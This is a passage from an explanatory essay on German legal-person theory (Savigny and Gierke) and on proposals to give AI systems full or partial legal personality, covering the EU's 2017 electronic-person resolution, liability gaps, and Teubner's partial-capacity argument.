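# The German juristische Person and the question of legal personality for AI

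## What a juristische Person is, and how Savigny and Gierke explained it

In German law, a *juristische Person* (legal person) is an entity other than a human being, such as a registered association, a company or a foundation, that the law treats as having rights and duties. It can own land, employ people, sue and owe money, and the people who run it are generally not liable for its debts. Other civil-law countries have the same institution, which the French call *personne morale*. The German rules are in the general part of the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, BGB), in force since 1900, directly after the rules on human beings, or "natural persons". The Code does not define what kind of thing a legal person is, and lawyers still cite the answers of two nineteenth-century jurists. Friedrich Carl von Savigny (1779–1861) held that it was an artificial subject that the law admits for its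 own purposes, while Otto von Gierke (1841–1921) held that it was a real social being that the law recognises rather than invents.

### Legal capacity

A person in the legal sense has *Rechtsfähigkeit* (legal capacity), the ability to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. Under section 1 of the Code, human beings have it from the moment their birth is complete, though under section 2 they reach majority only at eighteen (Haufe, *§§ 1 - 240a Buch 1 Allgemeiner Teil*). A newborn who inherits a house owns it at once but cannot sell it. German lawyers call the ability to exercise one's rights *Handlungsfähigkeit* (capacity to act), and Hetterich (2016), in *Mensch und „Person“*, a historical study of section 1, treats it as distinct from *Rechtsfähigkeit*. One of the points on which Savigny and Gierke disagreed was whether a legal person is like the newborn, having rights but needing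 somebody else to act for it.

Legal capacity also differs from moral status, which concerns whether a being's interests count for their own sake. A company that exists only to hold a parking garage has legal capacity but no moral status. Savigny gave up the older German name "moral person" partly for this reason, writing that the concept has nothing to do with moral relations. The Hamburg company-law scholar Holger Fleischer (2023) recounts this in *Große Debatten im Gesellschaftsrecht*, a history of the dispute that reproduces its main passages.

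### How an association gains capacity, acts and becomes liable

To register as an association, a sailing club needs seven members and articles stating its purpose, name and seat. Its board applies to the local court, which must refuse the application if the papers do not meet the requirements. Under section 21 of the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* (Civil Code), in the extract published by Germany's Federal Returning Officer (Bundeswahlleiterin) with amendments to March 2026, the club gains legal capacity when it is entered in the register of associations. It then becomes a bearer of rights in addition to its members, with "eingetragener Verein" (registered association) after its name.

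Section 21 covers only associations whose purpose is not to run a business. Under section 22, a business association gets its legal capacity by a grant from the federal state where it has its seat, unless a special federal statute provides otherwise. Such statutes exist for the stock corporation and the limited liability company, so founders of businesses normally use those forms and the grant is rare. Capacity held by grant is also less secure, because under section 43 the authorities can withdraw it if the association pursues a purpose other than the one in its articles.

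The club now has rights but cannot act on its own, so section 26 requires a board, which represents the club in and out of court and has "the position of a statutory representative", the same position that parents have towards a child. If the board has several members, a majority of them can bind the club, while a letter to the club takes effect when it reaches any one board member. The members' meeting appoints the board and can normally dismiss it at any time. If board seats are vacant and the matter is urgent, the court fills them (section 29).

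Lawyers call the board an *organ*, a person or body whose acts count in law as the acts of the legal person. Under section 31, the association must pay for damage that the board, one of its members or another representative under its articles does to a third party, if the act gives rise to a claim for damages and the representative committed it in carrying out the office. The club therefore owes compensation if the chair opens a rotten jetty to the public for the regatta and a visitor breaks a leg, but not if the chair hits a neighbour in a private quarrel.

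The purpose stated in the club's articles does not limit its legal capacity. The Bundesnotarkammer, the federal chamber of notaries, points out that German civil law has no *ultra vires* doctrine, which would make a corporation's acts outside its stated objects void. A sailing club can therefore buy and own a vineyard. The articles can restrict the board's power to represent the club, but the restriction binds outsiders only if they knew of it or could have found it in the register.

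### Foundations

A foundation (*Stiftung*) has the same status, although it has no members. Parliament rewrote the Code's foundation sections with effect from July 2023, expanding them from nine provisions to thirty-six by the count in Roth (2022), *Das neue Stiftungsrecht ab 1.7.2023*. The first of these, section 80, is also the first provision in the Code to define a foundation. It describes a legal person without members, endowed with assets for the lasting fulfilment of a purpose that the founder has set.

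Bezirksregierung Detmold's *Informationen zur Stiftungsgründung und Stiftungsarbeit* (2024), a guide from a district authority with 625 recognised foundations, describes the steps for forming a foundation, which differ from those for a club. The founder declares the foundation, during life or in a will, dedicates assets to it, and gives it articles with a name, a seat, a purpose and rules for forming a board. The state authority then recognises the foundation, which gives it legal capacity. From then on, the foundation has a claim to the promised assets, against the founder if necessary, and the founder permanently gives them up. The foundation must have a board, which represents it as a club's board does. The rule on liability for organs also applies.

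A club's members supervise its board. A foundation has no members or owners, so a state authority checks that the board follows the founder's will, pursues the purpose and preserves the capital. This absence of members and owners matters to the argument over whether every legal person needs human beings behind it. The same guide describes a cheaper alternative, the "dependent" foundation, in which the founder gives the money to a trustee, who must keep it separate and spend it on the purpose. No authority recognises or supervises a dependent foundation. Because it is not a legal person, the trustee owns the money and makes the contracts.

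### Partnerships and partial legal capacity

So far capacity and legal personality have gone together, but the civil-law partnership (*Gesellschaft bürgerlichen Rechts*) separates them. It arises whenever two or more people agree to pursue a common purpose, and it needs no registration. The Code regulates it among the contracts rather than in the title on legal persons. For most of the Code's history, lawyers argued over whether such a partnership could itself hold rights or whether the partners held everything jointly.

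On 29 January 2001, in a case about a building consortium, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a civil-law partnership has legal capacity so far as it creates rights and duties of its own by taking part in legal dealings. The headnote appears in *Zur Haftung einer Gesellschaft bürgerlichen Rechts* (2001), published in a bulletin of the accident insurers' federation, HVBG. A note in the German Law Journal, *Federal Court of Justice (BGH) hands down landmark judgment* (2001), called it a "radical novelty" that the partnership could now sue and be sued as a single entity. The court's practical reason, as the justice ministry explained in its later reform draft, *RefE Personengesellschaftsrecht*, was that many partnerships exist for the long term and for purposes that they can reach only by dealing with outsiders. In 2009 the court went further and let partnerships appear in the land register.

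This is *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, which is limited to the particular rights or functions that a purpose requires. The partnership is one example, and Hetterich discusses the unborn child as another, since German law lets a child inherit from someone who died before its birth, although under section 1 legal capacity begins only at birth.

The legislature has since codified the partnership's position. Under the law in force since January 2024, which *Gesellschaftsrecht im Überblick* (Fest, 2026) locates in sections 705 to 740c, a partnership can acquire rights and incur liabilities if the partners intend it to take part in legal dealings, but not if it only orders relations among them. This division between two kinds of partnership replaces the court's "so far as" wording. However, a partnership with capacity is still not a juristische Person. Section 14 lists it as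 a third category beside natural and legal persons, and its partners remain personally liable for its debts.

The jurist Fritz Fabricius proposed in 1963 that the capacity of legal persons proper should always be relative to purpose. Fleischer considers that idea superseded. A company today can in principle do anything in law that a human being can, with exceptions that depend on the particular rule.

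### Savigny's fiction theory

Savigny published his account in 1840, in the second volume of *System des heutigen römischen Rechts* (System of Modern Roman Law). In section 60, he writes that all law exists for the sake of the moral freedom that dwells in each human being, a premise that Fleischer traces to Kant's ethics. Savigny concludes that the original concept of a person has to coincide with the concept of a human being: "Every individual human being, and only the individual human being, has legal capacity."

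Savigny introduces the legal person more than two hundred pages later, in section 85, where he extends capacity to artificial subjects that the law assumes "by mere fiction" and only for legal purposes. This is consistent with the word "only" in his earlier formula, because the formula is about the original concept of the person, and the legal person is an addition to that concept.

Savigny limits artificial legal personality to private law, and within private law to property, excluding family relations. He considers property by its nature an extension of power, a means of securing and enlarging free activity, and thinks this relation fits an artificial subject as well as a human one. He therefore defines a legal person as an artificially assumed subject capable of holding property. In a corporation, the rights belong to an "ideal whole" rather than to any member or even all the members together,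 and this whole stays the same when every member has been replaced.

Savigny also derives the need for state approval from the premise about human freedom. He argues that a human being's body shows everyone that he is a person with a claim to legal capacity. An ideal subject has no such visible sign, and only the will of the highest power can supply a substitute. He adds that if private people could create legal persons as they pleased, everyone's legal position would be uncertain, and dishonest people would exploit this.

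Savigny's "fiction" is a legal rule that treats a juristische Person like a human being in matters of property. He did not ask what the group is in social reality. Later critics charged him with denying that human groups exist, but Fleischer rejects the charge, and the texts support him. Savigny's examples were towns and villages, not businesses. Prussia had introduced the joint-stock company for railways in 1838, but his 1840 volume does not mention it.

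### Gierke's reply

Gierke belonged to the Germanists, scholars who looked for the roots of German law in native associations and guilds instead of in Rome. His teacher Georg Beseler had argued in 1847 that legal persons could come into being without the will of the state. Gierke developed this into a theory over several decades and defended it most combatively in a 1902 address, *Das Wesen der menschlichen Verbände* (The Nature of Human Associations). He complained there that the fiction theory makes the legal person an invented unity, a "creation out of nothing". He called it a "bloodless ghost" and a scarecrow dressed up as a human being, which had no place in law because law deals with real things.

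Gierke states his position most clearly in the first volume of *Deutsches Privatrecht* (1895), which Fleischer quotes at length. He argues that an association is a real and full person like the individual, but a composite one. Its legal capacity covers public as well as private law and is not limited to property. That capacity is narrower than a human being's, because an association cannot marry or have children, but in one respect it is wider, because an association has powers over its own members that no individual has over another.

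Gierke also held that the association can act. He rejected the view that it is a "dead conceptual thing" that other persons must represent. In his view, it wills and acts itself, though only through organs made up of individual human beings. This was his answer to the comparison with the newborn. Parents who sell a child's house are acting for another person, but on Gierke's view a board signs a contract as part of the association, so the association itself has signed.

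Gierke knew that this theory of real corporate personality was easy to caricature. In the 1902 address he warned that comparing an association with a living body can make something clearer but cannot explain it, and he admitted that the organic theory had not always kept within those limits. He also held that an association is a person only by force of a legal rule. In his view the law can grant or refuse the status, but a legislator who does so arbitrarily offends against the very idea of law. For this reason Fleischer places Savigny and Gierke much closer together than the textbooks do. Both thought the state's approval was necessary, but for Savigny it gives the group something it lacks, while for Gierke it acknowledges something the group already has, so a refusal must be justified.

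The dispute was partly political. Beseler and Gierke wanted to replace state permits with a system of free association, though Fleischer warns that both camps included supporters and opponents of free association. The Code still contains both systems. The sailing club registers under section 21, while a business association needs a state grant under section 22.

### What each theory requires of an entity

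For Savigny, the conditions for being a juristische Person are almost entirely legal. The entity needs a role in the law of property and the approval of the state. It needs no mind or will of its own, and after its founding it hardly needs members. For Gierke, there must already be an organised body of human beings before the law comes in at all, with a common will that is legally independent of its members' individual wills and organs through which that will can act.

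The two theories give different results for a company with a single shareholder. Savigny, following Roman law, taught that a voluntary corporation needs three members to begin but can continue with one. Gierke thought it could not continue with one, because a single member cannot form a body of persons with a common will distinct from his own. He concluded that a stock corporation ceased to be a person once one shareholder owned all its shares. In 1888 the Imperial Court (*Reichsgericht*) reached the same result as Savigny in a case about a Prussian mining company, citing the Roman text, and German courts have kept to that result since. One-owner companies are now so common that Gierke's theory, taken strictly, misdescribes a large part of the law it was meant to explain.

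Gierke's theory had the advantage on liability for wrongs. Savigny argued that every true wrong requires intent or negligence, and that a legal person is as incapable of these as an infant or a madman. Even his fellow Romanists disagreed, and Heinrich Dernburg called the result impractical and contrary to people's sense of justice. Gierke could treat the wrongs an organ commits within its competence as the corporation's own, and by 1893 the Imperial Court had adopted his position. Criminal law has stayed closer to Savigny's, since German courts still do not convict legal persons of crimes, although the authorities can fine them.

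In 1954 the French Court of Cassation took Gierke's side of the argument, holding that legal personality is not created by statute and belongs in principle to every group that can express itself collectively in defence of lawful interests. It therefore recognised the works council as a legal person, although the legislature had said nothing on the point.

### The Code's silence and Dewey's objection

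The drafters of the BGB knew the dispute well but declined to settle it. They wrote in the official reasons of 1888 that constructing and justifying the concept of the legal person is "the task of scholarship". They described only its content, in terms that sound like Savigny, as the capacity to hold property, which in itself belongs only to natural persons and which the law attaches to an association of people or a fund of assets. Section 31 has the effect that Gierke wanted, and many writers count it as his victory, but the drafters defended it as expedient. They reasoned, in Savigny's vocabulary, that a corporation that gains the power to act through representatives must also bear the disadvantages of this "artificially granted" representation.

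German interest in the theories faded soon after 1900, once statute had fixed capacity and liability. The legal historian Helmut Coing later judged that the discussion had been abandoned without reaching a conclusion.

In the United States, where Gierke's ideas had found many followers, the philosopher John Dewey argued against relying on theories of what legal persons are. According to Fleischer's summary, Dewey's 1926 article in the Yale Law Journal, "The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality", argues that courts should decide practical questions by looking at the consequences of a decision. It considers deducing an answer from a theory worthless, because lawyers had used each of the theories to support opposite conclusions. In his Oxford inaugural lecture of 1953, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed asking under what conditions the law ascribes liabilities to corporations,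 instead of asking "What is a corporation?"

The dispute has nevertheless returned, because courts and legislators now face questions that the old codes left open, such as whether companies have a religion or social duties. Fleischer does not rule out that lawyers will apply the two theories to the "electronic person", a proposed legal person consisting of a robot or AI system.

Newer cases also support Dewey's argument. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the United States Supreme Court considered whether a chain of craft shops controlled by an evangelical family could claim religious freedom and so refuse to pay for its employees' contraception. Justice Alito, for the majority, called the corporation's personhood a legal fiction whose purpose is to protect human beings, and he granted the company the exemption. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, quoted the old description of a corporation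 as an "artificial being" and would have denied it. Both justices started from the fiction and reached opposite conclusions. In the debate on corporate social responsibility, some economists of law likewise argue that a fiction can have no moral duties, while other scholars argue that a creature of the state must accept whatever duties the state attaches to it.

Fleischer concedes that neither theory can decide cases by itself but thinks the charge of arbitrariness goes too far. The fiction theory goes with the view that only individuals ultimately matter in law, and the theory of real personality with the view that groups are more than the sum of their members, so a lawyer who relies on either reveals something about his starting point. The German cases also suggest a middle position. Savigny and Gierke drew definite and opposed conclusions from their theories about the one-owner company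 and liability for wrongs. The courts accepted Savigny's answer on the first and Gierke's on the second, so a theory of the legal person can hardly have decided between them.

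## The electronic person: the European Parliament's proposal and its fate

The idea of making a robot or AI system an electronic person, or ePerson, entered political debate in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status for the most sophisticated robots. The Commission never proposed it, and the EU widened manufacturers' liability instead. German scholars have still continued to work out how an electronic person would function and who would pay for the harm it caused.

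### The case for a new legal person

Legal systems already give legal capacity to things that are not human when this is useful, as German law does with the foundation. The American legal scholar Christopher Stone wrote that the lawyer's world "is peopled with inanimate right-holders", and gave trusts, corporations, nation-states and ships as examples. *Tool or Colleague?* uses the same examples, although it argues against personhood for AI. *Beyond Personhood*, which starts with Roman law, finds that legal personhood has historically served practical goals of governance and has not depended on moral agency. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer on an entity, often to solve a concrete problem. In its view, a society can take the bundle apart and confer only what the problem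 calls for.

None of this requires a machine to be conscious or to deserve protection. An injured person needs a defendant whom a court can identify and who has money to pay. A registered robot with some assets or insurance could meet both conditions just as well as a company whose only asset is a parking garage.

The nineteenth-century theories do not rule out an electronic person either. Linardatos (2021) argues in *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht*, the most detailed German design for an electronic person, that under the fiction theory a machine would need only an act of the state to become a person. Gierke thought it absurd to make a person of something that had never had a will, but he conceded that a legal order could personify gods, animals, plots of land or documents.

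These precedents show that a legislator could create an electronic person. The main reason supporters give for creating one is a gap in liability law.

### The responsibility gap

Lawyers speak of a responsibility gap when an autonomous system causes harm for which existing law holds no one liable. The general German rule on compensation requires that someone acted intentionally or negligently. Suppose a warehouse robot that adjusts its routes from experience takes a new path and knocks a rack onto a visitor. The owner maintained the robot properly, the manufacturer tested it thoroughly, and neither could have foreseen the new path. Beckers and Teubner state in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* that nobody is liable under present law if the people involved took care.

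The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, noted that the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which did not require negligence, covered only manufacturing defects, and only if the injured person could prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. A robot that learns from experience may do harm without any such defect. The resolution identified a similar difficulty with machines that choose their contracting partners and negotiate the terms.

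In *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a Tübingen dissertation on the grounds for recognising an ePerson, Hawighorst (2026) looks for the gap in contract formation, liability for breach of contract, and liability to people with whom there is no contract. In contract formation, it may be unclear whose declaration an unforeseen offer counts as.

However, Beckers and Teubner's sentence is too sweeping for German law as a whole. The registered keeper of a car must pay for damage it causes in operation even if the keeper was careful, and this does not change when the car drives itself. The European Parliament also acknowledged that manufacturers, owners or users could be strictly liable (liable without fault) for what a robot does. A legislator can therefore close the gap in two ways, by adding the machine as a new defendant or by making an existing person pay without fault. Much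 of the dispute over the electronic person is about whether the first has any advantage over the second.

### From the 2016 draft to the 2017 resolution

The Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics in January 2015. The committee's draft report of 31 May 2016, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), listed the electronic person as the last of six options that the Commission should explore. The final resolution keeps the list and the option, but with weaker wording.

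| | Draft, paragraph 31(f) | Resolution, paragraph 59(f) |
|---|---|---|
| When | No time given | "in the long run" |
| What the status contains | "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good damage | Responsibility for making good damage, with no mention of rights |
| Where it applies | "applying electronic personality" where robots decide autonomously | "possibly applying electronic personality" in such cases |

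Other passages changed more. Delvaux had written that the greater a robot's autonomy, the lower the responsibility of other parties should be. In the final text, greater autonomy increases the responsibility of the robot's trainer, and the members added that for the present "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Her draft also let a robot's compensation fund receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's services, which would in effect have given the robot an income. The Parliament deleted this provision, which began with "but also", and left the matching "not only" in the text.

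*Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), the European Parliament committee's list of amendments from October, includes a proposal by three members to warn that any liability framework for robots might come too early and hinder innovation. The final text omits the warning.

The resolution changed no law. The EU treaties allow the Parliament to ask the Commission for a legislative proposal, but the Commission decides whether to make one. In paragraph 59, the Parliament asked the Commission only to consider "all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of a future law. The Parliament's proposed criteria for a smart robot also included "at least a minor physical support", so software without a body, such as a trading program on a rented server, would probably not have qualified.

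Published counts of the vote differ. The European Parliament's procedure file, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, while the Parliament's press release of the same day gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. On either count, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one. But the text also covered drones, care robots, jobs and research funding, so the result is weak evidence of how much support the electronic person had.

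### How an electronic person would work

Under the Parliament's proposal, an individual number in an EU register would link each robot to a compensation fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up the nature of the fund, the limits of its liability for property damage and the names of the contributors. Owners or producers would take out compulsory insurance, as car owners do, and the fund would pay compensation where there was no insurance cover.

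Linardatos turns these parts into a form of legal person and drafts a statute for it. The purpose of this legal person is to direct liability claims to one place, which he calls a "one-stop shop". He does not claim that the machine is a person in a philosophical or moral sense. An accident with a connected machine may involve the manufacturer, a separate software supplier, a data service and the operator, and an injured outsider can rarely find out which of them made the mistake. With an electronic person, the outsider would sue one defendant, and the businesses behind it would divide the liability through their contributions to its fund.

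Under the Civil Code, associations acquire legal personality either by registration or by state grant. Linardatos would require both an official grant and compliance with fixed statutory conditions to create an electronic person. It would need a stated purpose, a means of identification, and representatives and administrators. It would also need either its own capital or insurance, and he drafts alternative rules for each. He regards a cost of entry as indispensable under any version.

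Hawighorst limits the candidates to autonomous systems at the "front end", those that deal with outsiders. This closely parallels the civil-law partnership, whose capacity also depends on dealings with outsiders. Her design likewise includes a duty to register, assets to meet claims, and representation through an organ. She sees no need to give such systems the protective rights that humans have on moral grounds, such as protection against suffering.

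Of these elements, the assets matter most to an injured person. A reviewer of Meik Thöne's *Autonome Systeme und deliktische Haftung* agrees with Thöne in rejecting the ePerson, arguing that it would be useless as a defendant without assets of its own. The reviewer compares the ePerson to the deodand, an old English rule based on the value of the thing that caused the harm. England replaced the deodand in the nineteenth century with strict liability combined with insurance.

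### A robot with 100,000 euros

Suppose a warehouse robot is an electronic person with 100,000 euros, and it starts a fire that does 1 million euros of damage to the workshop next door. The robot's money covers a tenth of the claim, and the design of its legal status determines who bears the other 900,000 euros.

| Design | Who bears the remaining 900,000 euros |
|---|---|
| The robot's own assets only, with full protection for its owner | The workshop's owner |
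| Capped fund, as in the draft by Delvaux | The workshop's owner, because the cap applies to property damage; for bodily injury there would be no cap |
| Compulsory insurance with cover of 500,000 euros | The insurer pays 500,000 and the workshop's owner bears 400,000 |
| Compulsory insurance with cover of 900,000 euros or more | The insurer, and through premiums the owners of all insured robots |
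| An electronic person that does not shield individuals, as Linardatos wants | The manufacturer or operator, so far as the law makes them liable |
| No electronic person, but strict liability of the operator | The operator, who owes the full million from the start |

In the first two designs the workshop's owner is much worse off than under strict liability, unless the operator is insolvent. Full insurance solves the problem, but a legislator can require insurance without making the robot a person, as with compulsory car insurance. The Parliament's list treated insurance and personhood as separate options. The electronic person does add a known defendant where several businesses might be at fault and each blames the others. A rule making all of them jointly liable would provide much of this benefit, and Linardatos compares that alternative separately.

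### Cheap entities and shared models

Limiting the owner's loss also reduces the incentive to take care. If the fire has a one per cent chance of happening in any year, the expected damage is 10,000 euros a year, but an owner who can lose only the robot's 100,000 euros expects to lose 1,000. A sprinkler costing 3,000 euros a year that removed the risk would save society money, but the owner would lose money by installing it.

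Ordinary companies have this problem too. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues in *Personhood for AI Entities* that it would be worse for AI, partly because AI entities cost almost nothing to create (abstract in Solum, November 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). A business that keeps fifty robots in a single company with 5 million euros can pay for the fire damage. If it makes each robot an electronic person with 100,000 euros, its total capital is the same, but the workshop's owner can claim only 100,000 euros. A minimum capital requirement for each entity does little to prevent this, and Zucca finds that the business would keep most of its protection from liability even if each entity contained a few units.

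Many entities also run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail together. Insurance and common funds depend on accidents being largely independent. If a thousand owners pay 1,000 euros each into a fund, it can cover one fire of this size, but not ten in the same week. The model's developer is best placed to prevent such a failure, but under current rules bears only a small part of the harm. Zucca compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender sells on the risk of its loans. The developer is in the lender's position, and the victims hold claims whose risk they cannot price. Lenders in a securitisation must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk, but Zucca calculates that a developer would have to keep nearly all the loss that its model's users cannot pay.

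Capital rules borrowed from insurance would not fix this. They require enough money to survive 99.5 per cent of years. A shared failure with a yearly probability of one in 500 falls outside that range, so making it even rarer may not reduce the capital a developer must hold.

Zucca leaves open the possibility of limited liability for AI entities. He would add up liability across all entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover that liability, and judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency.

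An American proposal from March 2026 already addresses part of the objection. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", which AI systems would run but identifiable human beings would have to own. Each of its acts would need a secure digital certificate, so that a court could trace the act to the owners even if the AI system behind it had split into copies or vanished. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Registering ownership in this way would also help with Zucca's first remedy, because a court could see which entities belong to the same owner.

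Arbel and colleagues also expect the AI systems in charge to take precautions voluntarily, since damages would use up the money and computing power they need for their goals. The corporation's assets limit this incentive, so it is weak when an entity with 100,000 euros can cause 1 million euros in damage. It also does not address defects in a shared model, which the systems may be unable to detect in themselves. Zucca's remedies are more convincing for large losses, but they make the developer and the common owner pay. The electronic person would then remain useful mainly in the role Linardatos has in mind, as a single party against which claims can be brought.

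### What the EU did instead

The EU institutions turned away from the electronic person within four years. Experts opposed it in an open letter in 2018, and in November 2019 a group of liability experts set up by the Commission advised against it. The group reasoned that harm from even fully autonomous technology generally arises from risks that the law can attribute to existing persons, and that where the law cannot do so, new duties for those persons are better than a new kind of person.

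The Parliament dropped the idea in a resolution of 20 October 2020, which declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed that operators of high-risk systems be liable regardless of fault, up to 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for property damage, and that they carry insurance. If the warehouse robot had counted as high-risk, its operator would have owed the workshop's owner the full 1 million euros.

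The Commission did not adopt that plan. Its September 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive left the national rules on fault in place and made fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a breach of duty had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

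The measure that survived is the new Product Liability Directive of October 2024. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. The German government presented a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's Product Liability Act of 1989 from the same date. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and holds its developer liable as a manufacturer, regardless of fault. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. They may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, find EU rules generally unfavourable to legal personality for AI and think courts are unlikely to grant it without legislation.

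The directive narrows the responsibility gap but does not close it. The product must still be defective, and a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive also protects only human beings and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A family whose house burned down could rely on it, but the owner of a workshop that burned down would normally have to prove negligence under the Civil Code.

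## Gunther Teubner's case for partial legal capacity

Gunther Teubner, an emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology in Frankfurt, would give software agents partial legal capacity but not full legal personality. By software agents he means programs that make decisions nobody has fixed in advance, such as concluding contracts. He wants to close the responsibility gap by treating the software's own conduct as the breach and making the business that uses the software answer for it. He developed the argument in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), an essay in the private-law journal *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis*, and condensed it in a 2019 article with the same main title for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, which also published several replies.

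### A legal person as a chain of communications

Teubner compares software with the juristische Person to avoid comparing it with human beings. Following the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann, he describes a collective actor as a chain of communications rather than as a group of people. For the sailing club, these would be the invitations, minutes, invoices and letters that refer to one another over the years. Such a chain becomes an actor under two conditions. Some of the communications must describe the chain itself, as when the minutes refer to "the club". People must also attribute particular communications to the club as its actions, so that a letter from the treasurer counts as the club's order for a new jetty.

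Teubner then treats a software agent as a flow of information to which people likewise attribute an identity and actions. In Luhmann's theory, communication consists of information, its utterance and its understanding. If a customer asks a shop's program whether a bicycle is in stock and understands the reply as a message containing that information, all three are present. In his view, social dealings, above all economic transactions, make the program an actor whether or not it has a mind. If legal persons never consisted of human minds, the lack of a mind is no reason to exclude software.

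Like Gierke, Teubner thinks the law responds to a social reality rather than inventing it, but his collective actor consists of messages instead of human beings. He can therefore explain the one-owner company, which Gierke's theory could not, because a company with a single shareholder still sends invoices and passes resolutions.

The parallel between clubs and software is looser than Teubner suggests. A club describes itself in its articles and minutes, but he does not show that a software agent does anything similar. In his account, the agent's identity comes from the people who deal with it. The sociologist Alfons Bora (2019), in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, a reply that largely supports Teubner, suggests a way to fill this gap. Linguists call words such as "I" and "you" shifters because whom they refer to depends on who is speaking. If a program takes a turn in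 a conversation and "I" comes to refer to it, others have an address to which they can attribute what it writes. Today's chatbots pass this test easily, but so would a telephone menu with the recorded sentence "I did not understand you", so the test cannot by itself justify legal status.

### When software counts as autonomous

For legal purposes, Teubner uses a narrower test, which he calls decision under uncertainty. The software must choose between alternatives by optimising several criteria, and its programmers must be unable to predict or explain its behaviour, and able only to correct it afterwards. A vending machine fails this test, but a pricing program that weighs stock, demand and the customer's replies passes if its developers cannot tell why it settles on a particular price. Teubner rejects stricter criteria such as consciousness or unaided learning because he thinks liability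 should begin well before software reaches that level. His test also covers programs without a body, which the European Parliament's 2017 criteria for smart robots would probably have excluded.

Teubner concludes that once businesses delegate such decisions to software, the law has to recognise the software's capacity to act. The legal theorist Marietta Auer disputes this in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019). She points out that construction planning and road traffic also produce unpredictable results, and sees no reason why such results should mark the threshold of legal autonomy. In private law, autonomy means the ability to arrange one's own affairs on one's own responsibility, for example by contract. Her objection to Teubner's use of the word "autonomy" is fair, but it does not defeat his proposal, because he wants the software to arrange its operator's affairs, as a representative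 does.

### Three risks and the status that answers each

Teubner uses the term "autonomy risk" for the risk that software will decide wrongly when an operator delegates a decision to it. He would give the software only the legal capacity it needs to act for its operator. It could conclude contracts on the operator's behalf, and its misconduct could count as a breach for which the operator is liable. It would not need property of its own.

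The association risk arises when people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) illustrate it with a partly invented version of the Panama Papers investigation, in which journalists used software to sort a huge number of documents about tax avoidance. The journalists might accuse an innocent company even though the software worked as intended and they checked its results properly. In *Digital Personhood?*, an English summary of his essay, Teubner would make the human-machine association itself the contracting party and hold it liable in such cases, with the software as one of its members.

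The network risk arises when many programs interact and nobody can identify an actor or a chain of causes. In the American "flash crash" of May 2010, for example, similarly programmed trading algorithms reinforced one another's behaviour. Teubner proposes that the law define a "risk pool" and attach liability to the harmful decisions themselves, whoever made them. Anyone whose actions or calculations fell within the pool would become a compulsory member and share the liability.

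This last proposal is hard to reconcile with his theory. In the German article, he writes that personification reaches its limits in such networks because there is no longer anything definite to personify. In the English summary, however, he says that all three solutions, including risk pools, give limited legal personhood to something non-human. Bora sees a related difficulty in that calling something an action attributes it to an actor, and these networks may not have one. He would say instead that the law constructs an address for liability so that the search for causes can stop.

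### Why not a full legal person?

Teubner rejects full personality because software agents work for somebody else. A program that buys stock for a shop needs the power to bind the shop, but it does not need a bank account or a right to sue. Beckers and Teubner add that full personality would make sense only if algorithms became economic actors pursuing their own interests. In their view, it would also fail in the other two situations. A human-machine association has no single responsible actor, and an injured person would still have to find out which electronic person in a network was responsible.

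Jan-Erik Schirmer, in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, supports partial capacity for a different reason. He thinks legal personality in Western legal systems is above all a moral matter, and that a full person presumptively has every right. If AI systems became persons, lawyers would have to justify denying them worker protection or even constitutional rights. He calls this the "humanization trap". Partial capacity reverses the burden, because an AI system would start with no rights and lawyers would have to justify adding each one. His model is the company still being formed, which can already buy goods and hire staff for its formation but lacks any capacity that depends on registration.

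Schirmer regards today's systems as "sophisticated servants" and argues that their legal capacity should extend as far as that function requires, in contract formation and perhaps in criminal law. He does not rely on a theory of communication or propose a separate status for associations or networks. He also presents this limited capacity as a way to gain time while nobody knows how AI will develop.

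German company law gives little support to Teubner's fear of a trap. A company has general legal capacity but no right to paid holiday. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, extends fundamental rights to domestic legal persons only so far as the nature of each right permits. The fear is more plausible as a prediction about politics, where the word "person" may well encourage demands that would not arise under company law.

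### A bicycle shop's software agent

Suppose a bicycle shop uses a software agent that negotiates prices and advises customers. The agent sells a courier an electric bicycle worth 4,000 euros for 2,500. The courier later asks which charger fits, and the agent recommends the wrong one. The charger ruins the battery, which costs 700 euros, and the courier loses 500 euros in earnings. The battery also catches fire and destroys a neighbour's motorcycle worth 3,000 euros. The shop chose, tested and monitored the software carefully, and the programmers could not have foreseen the mistake.

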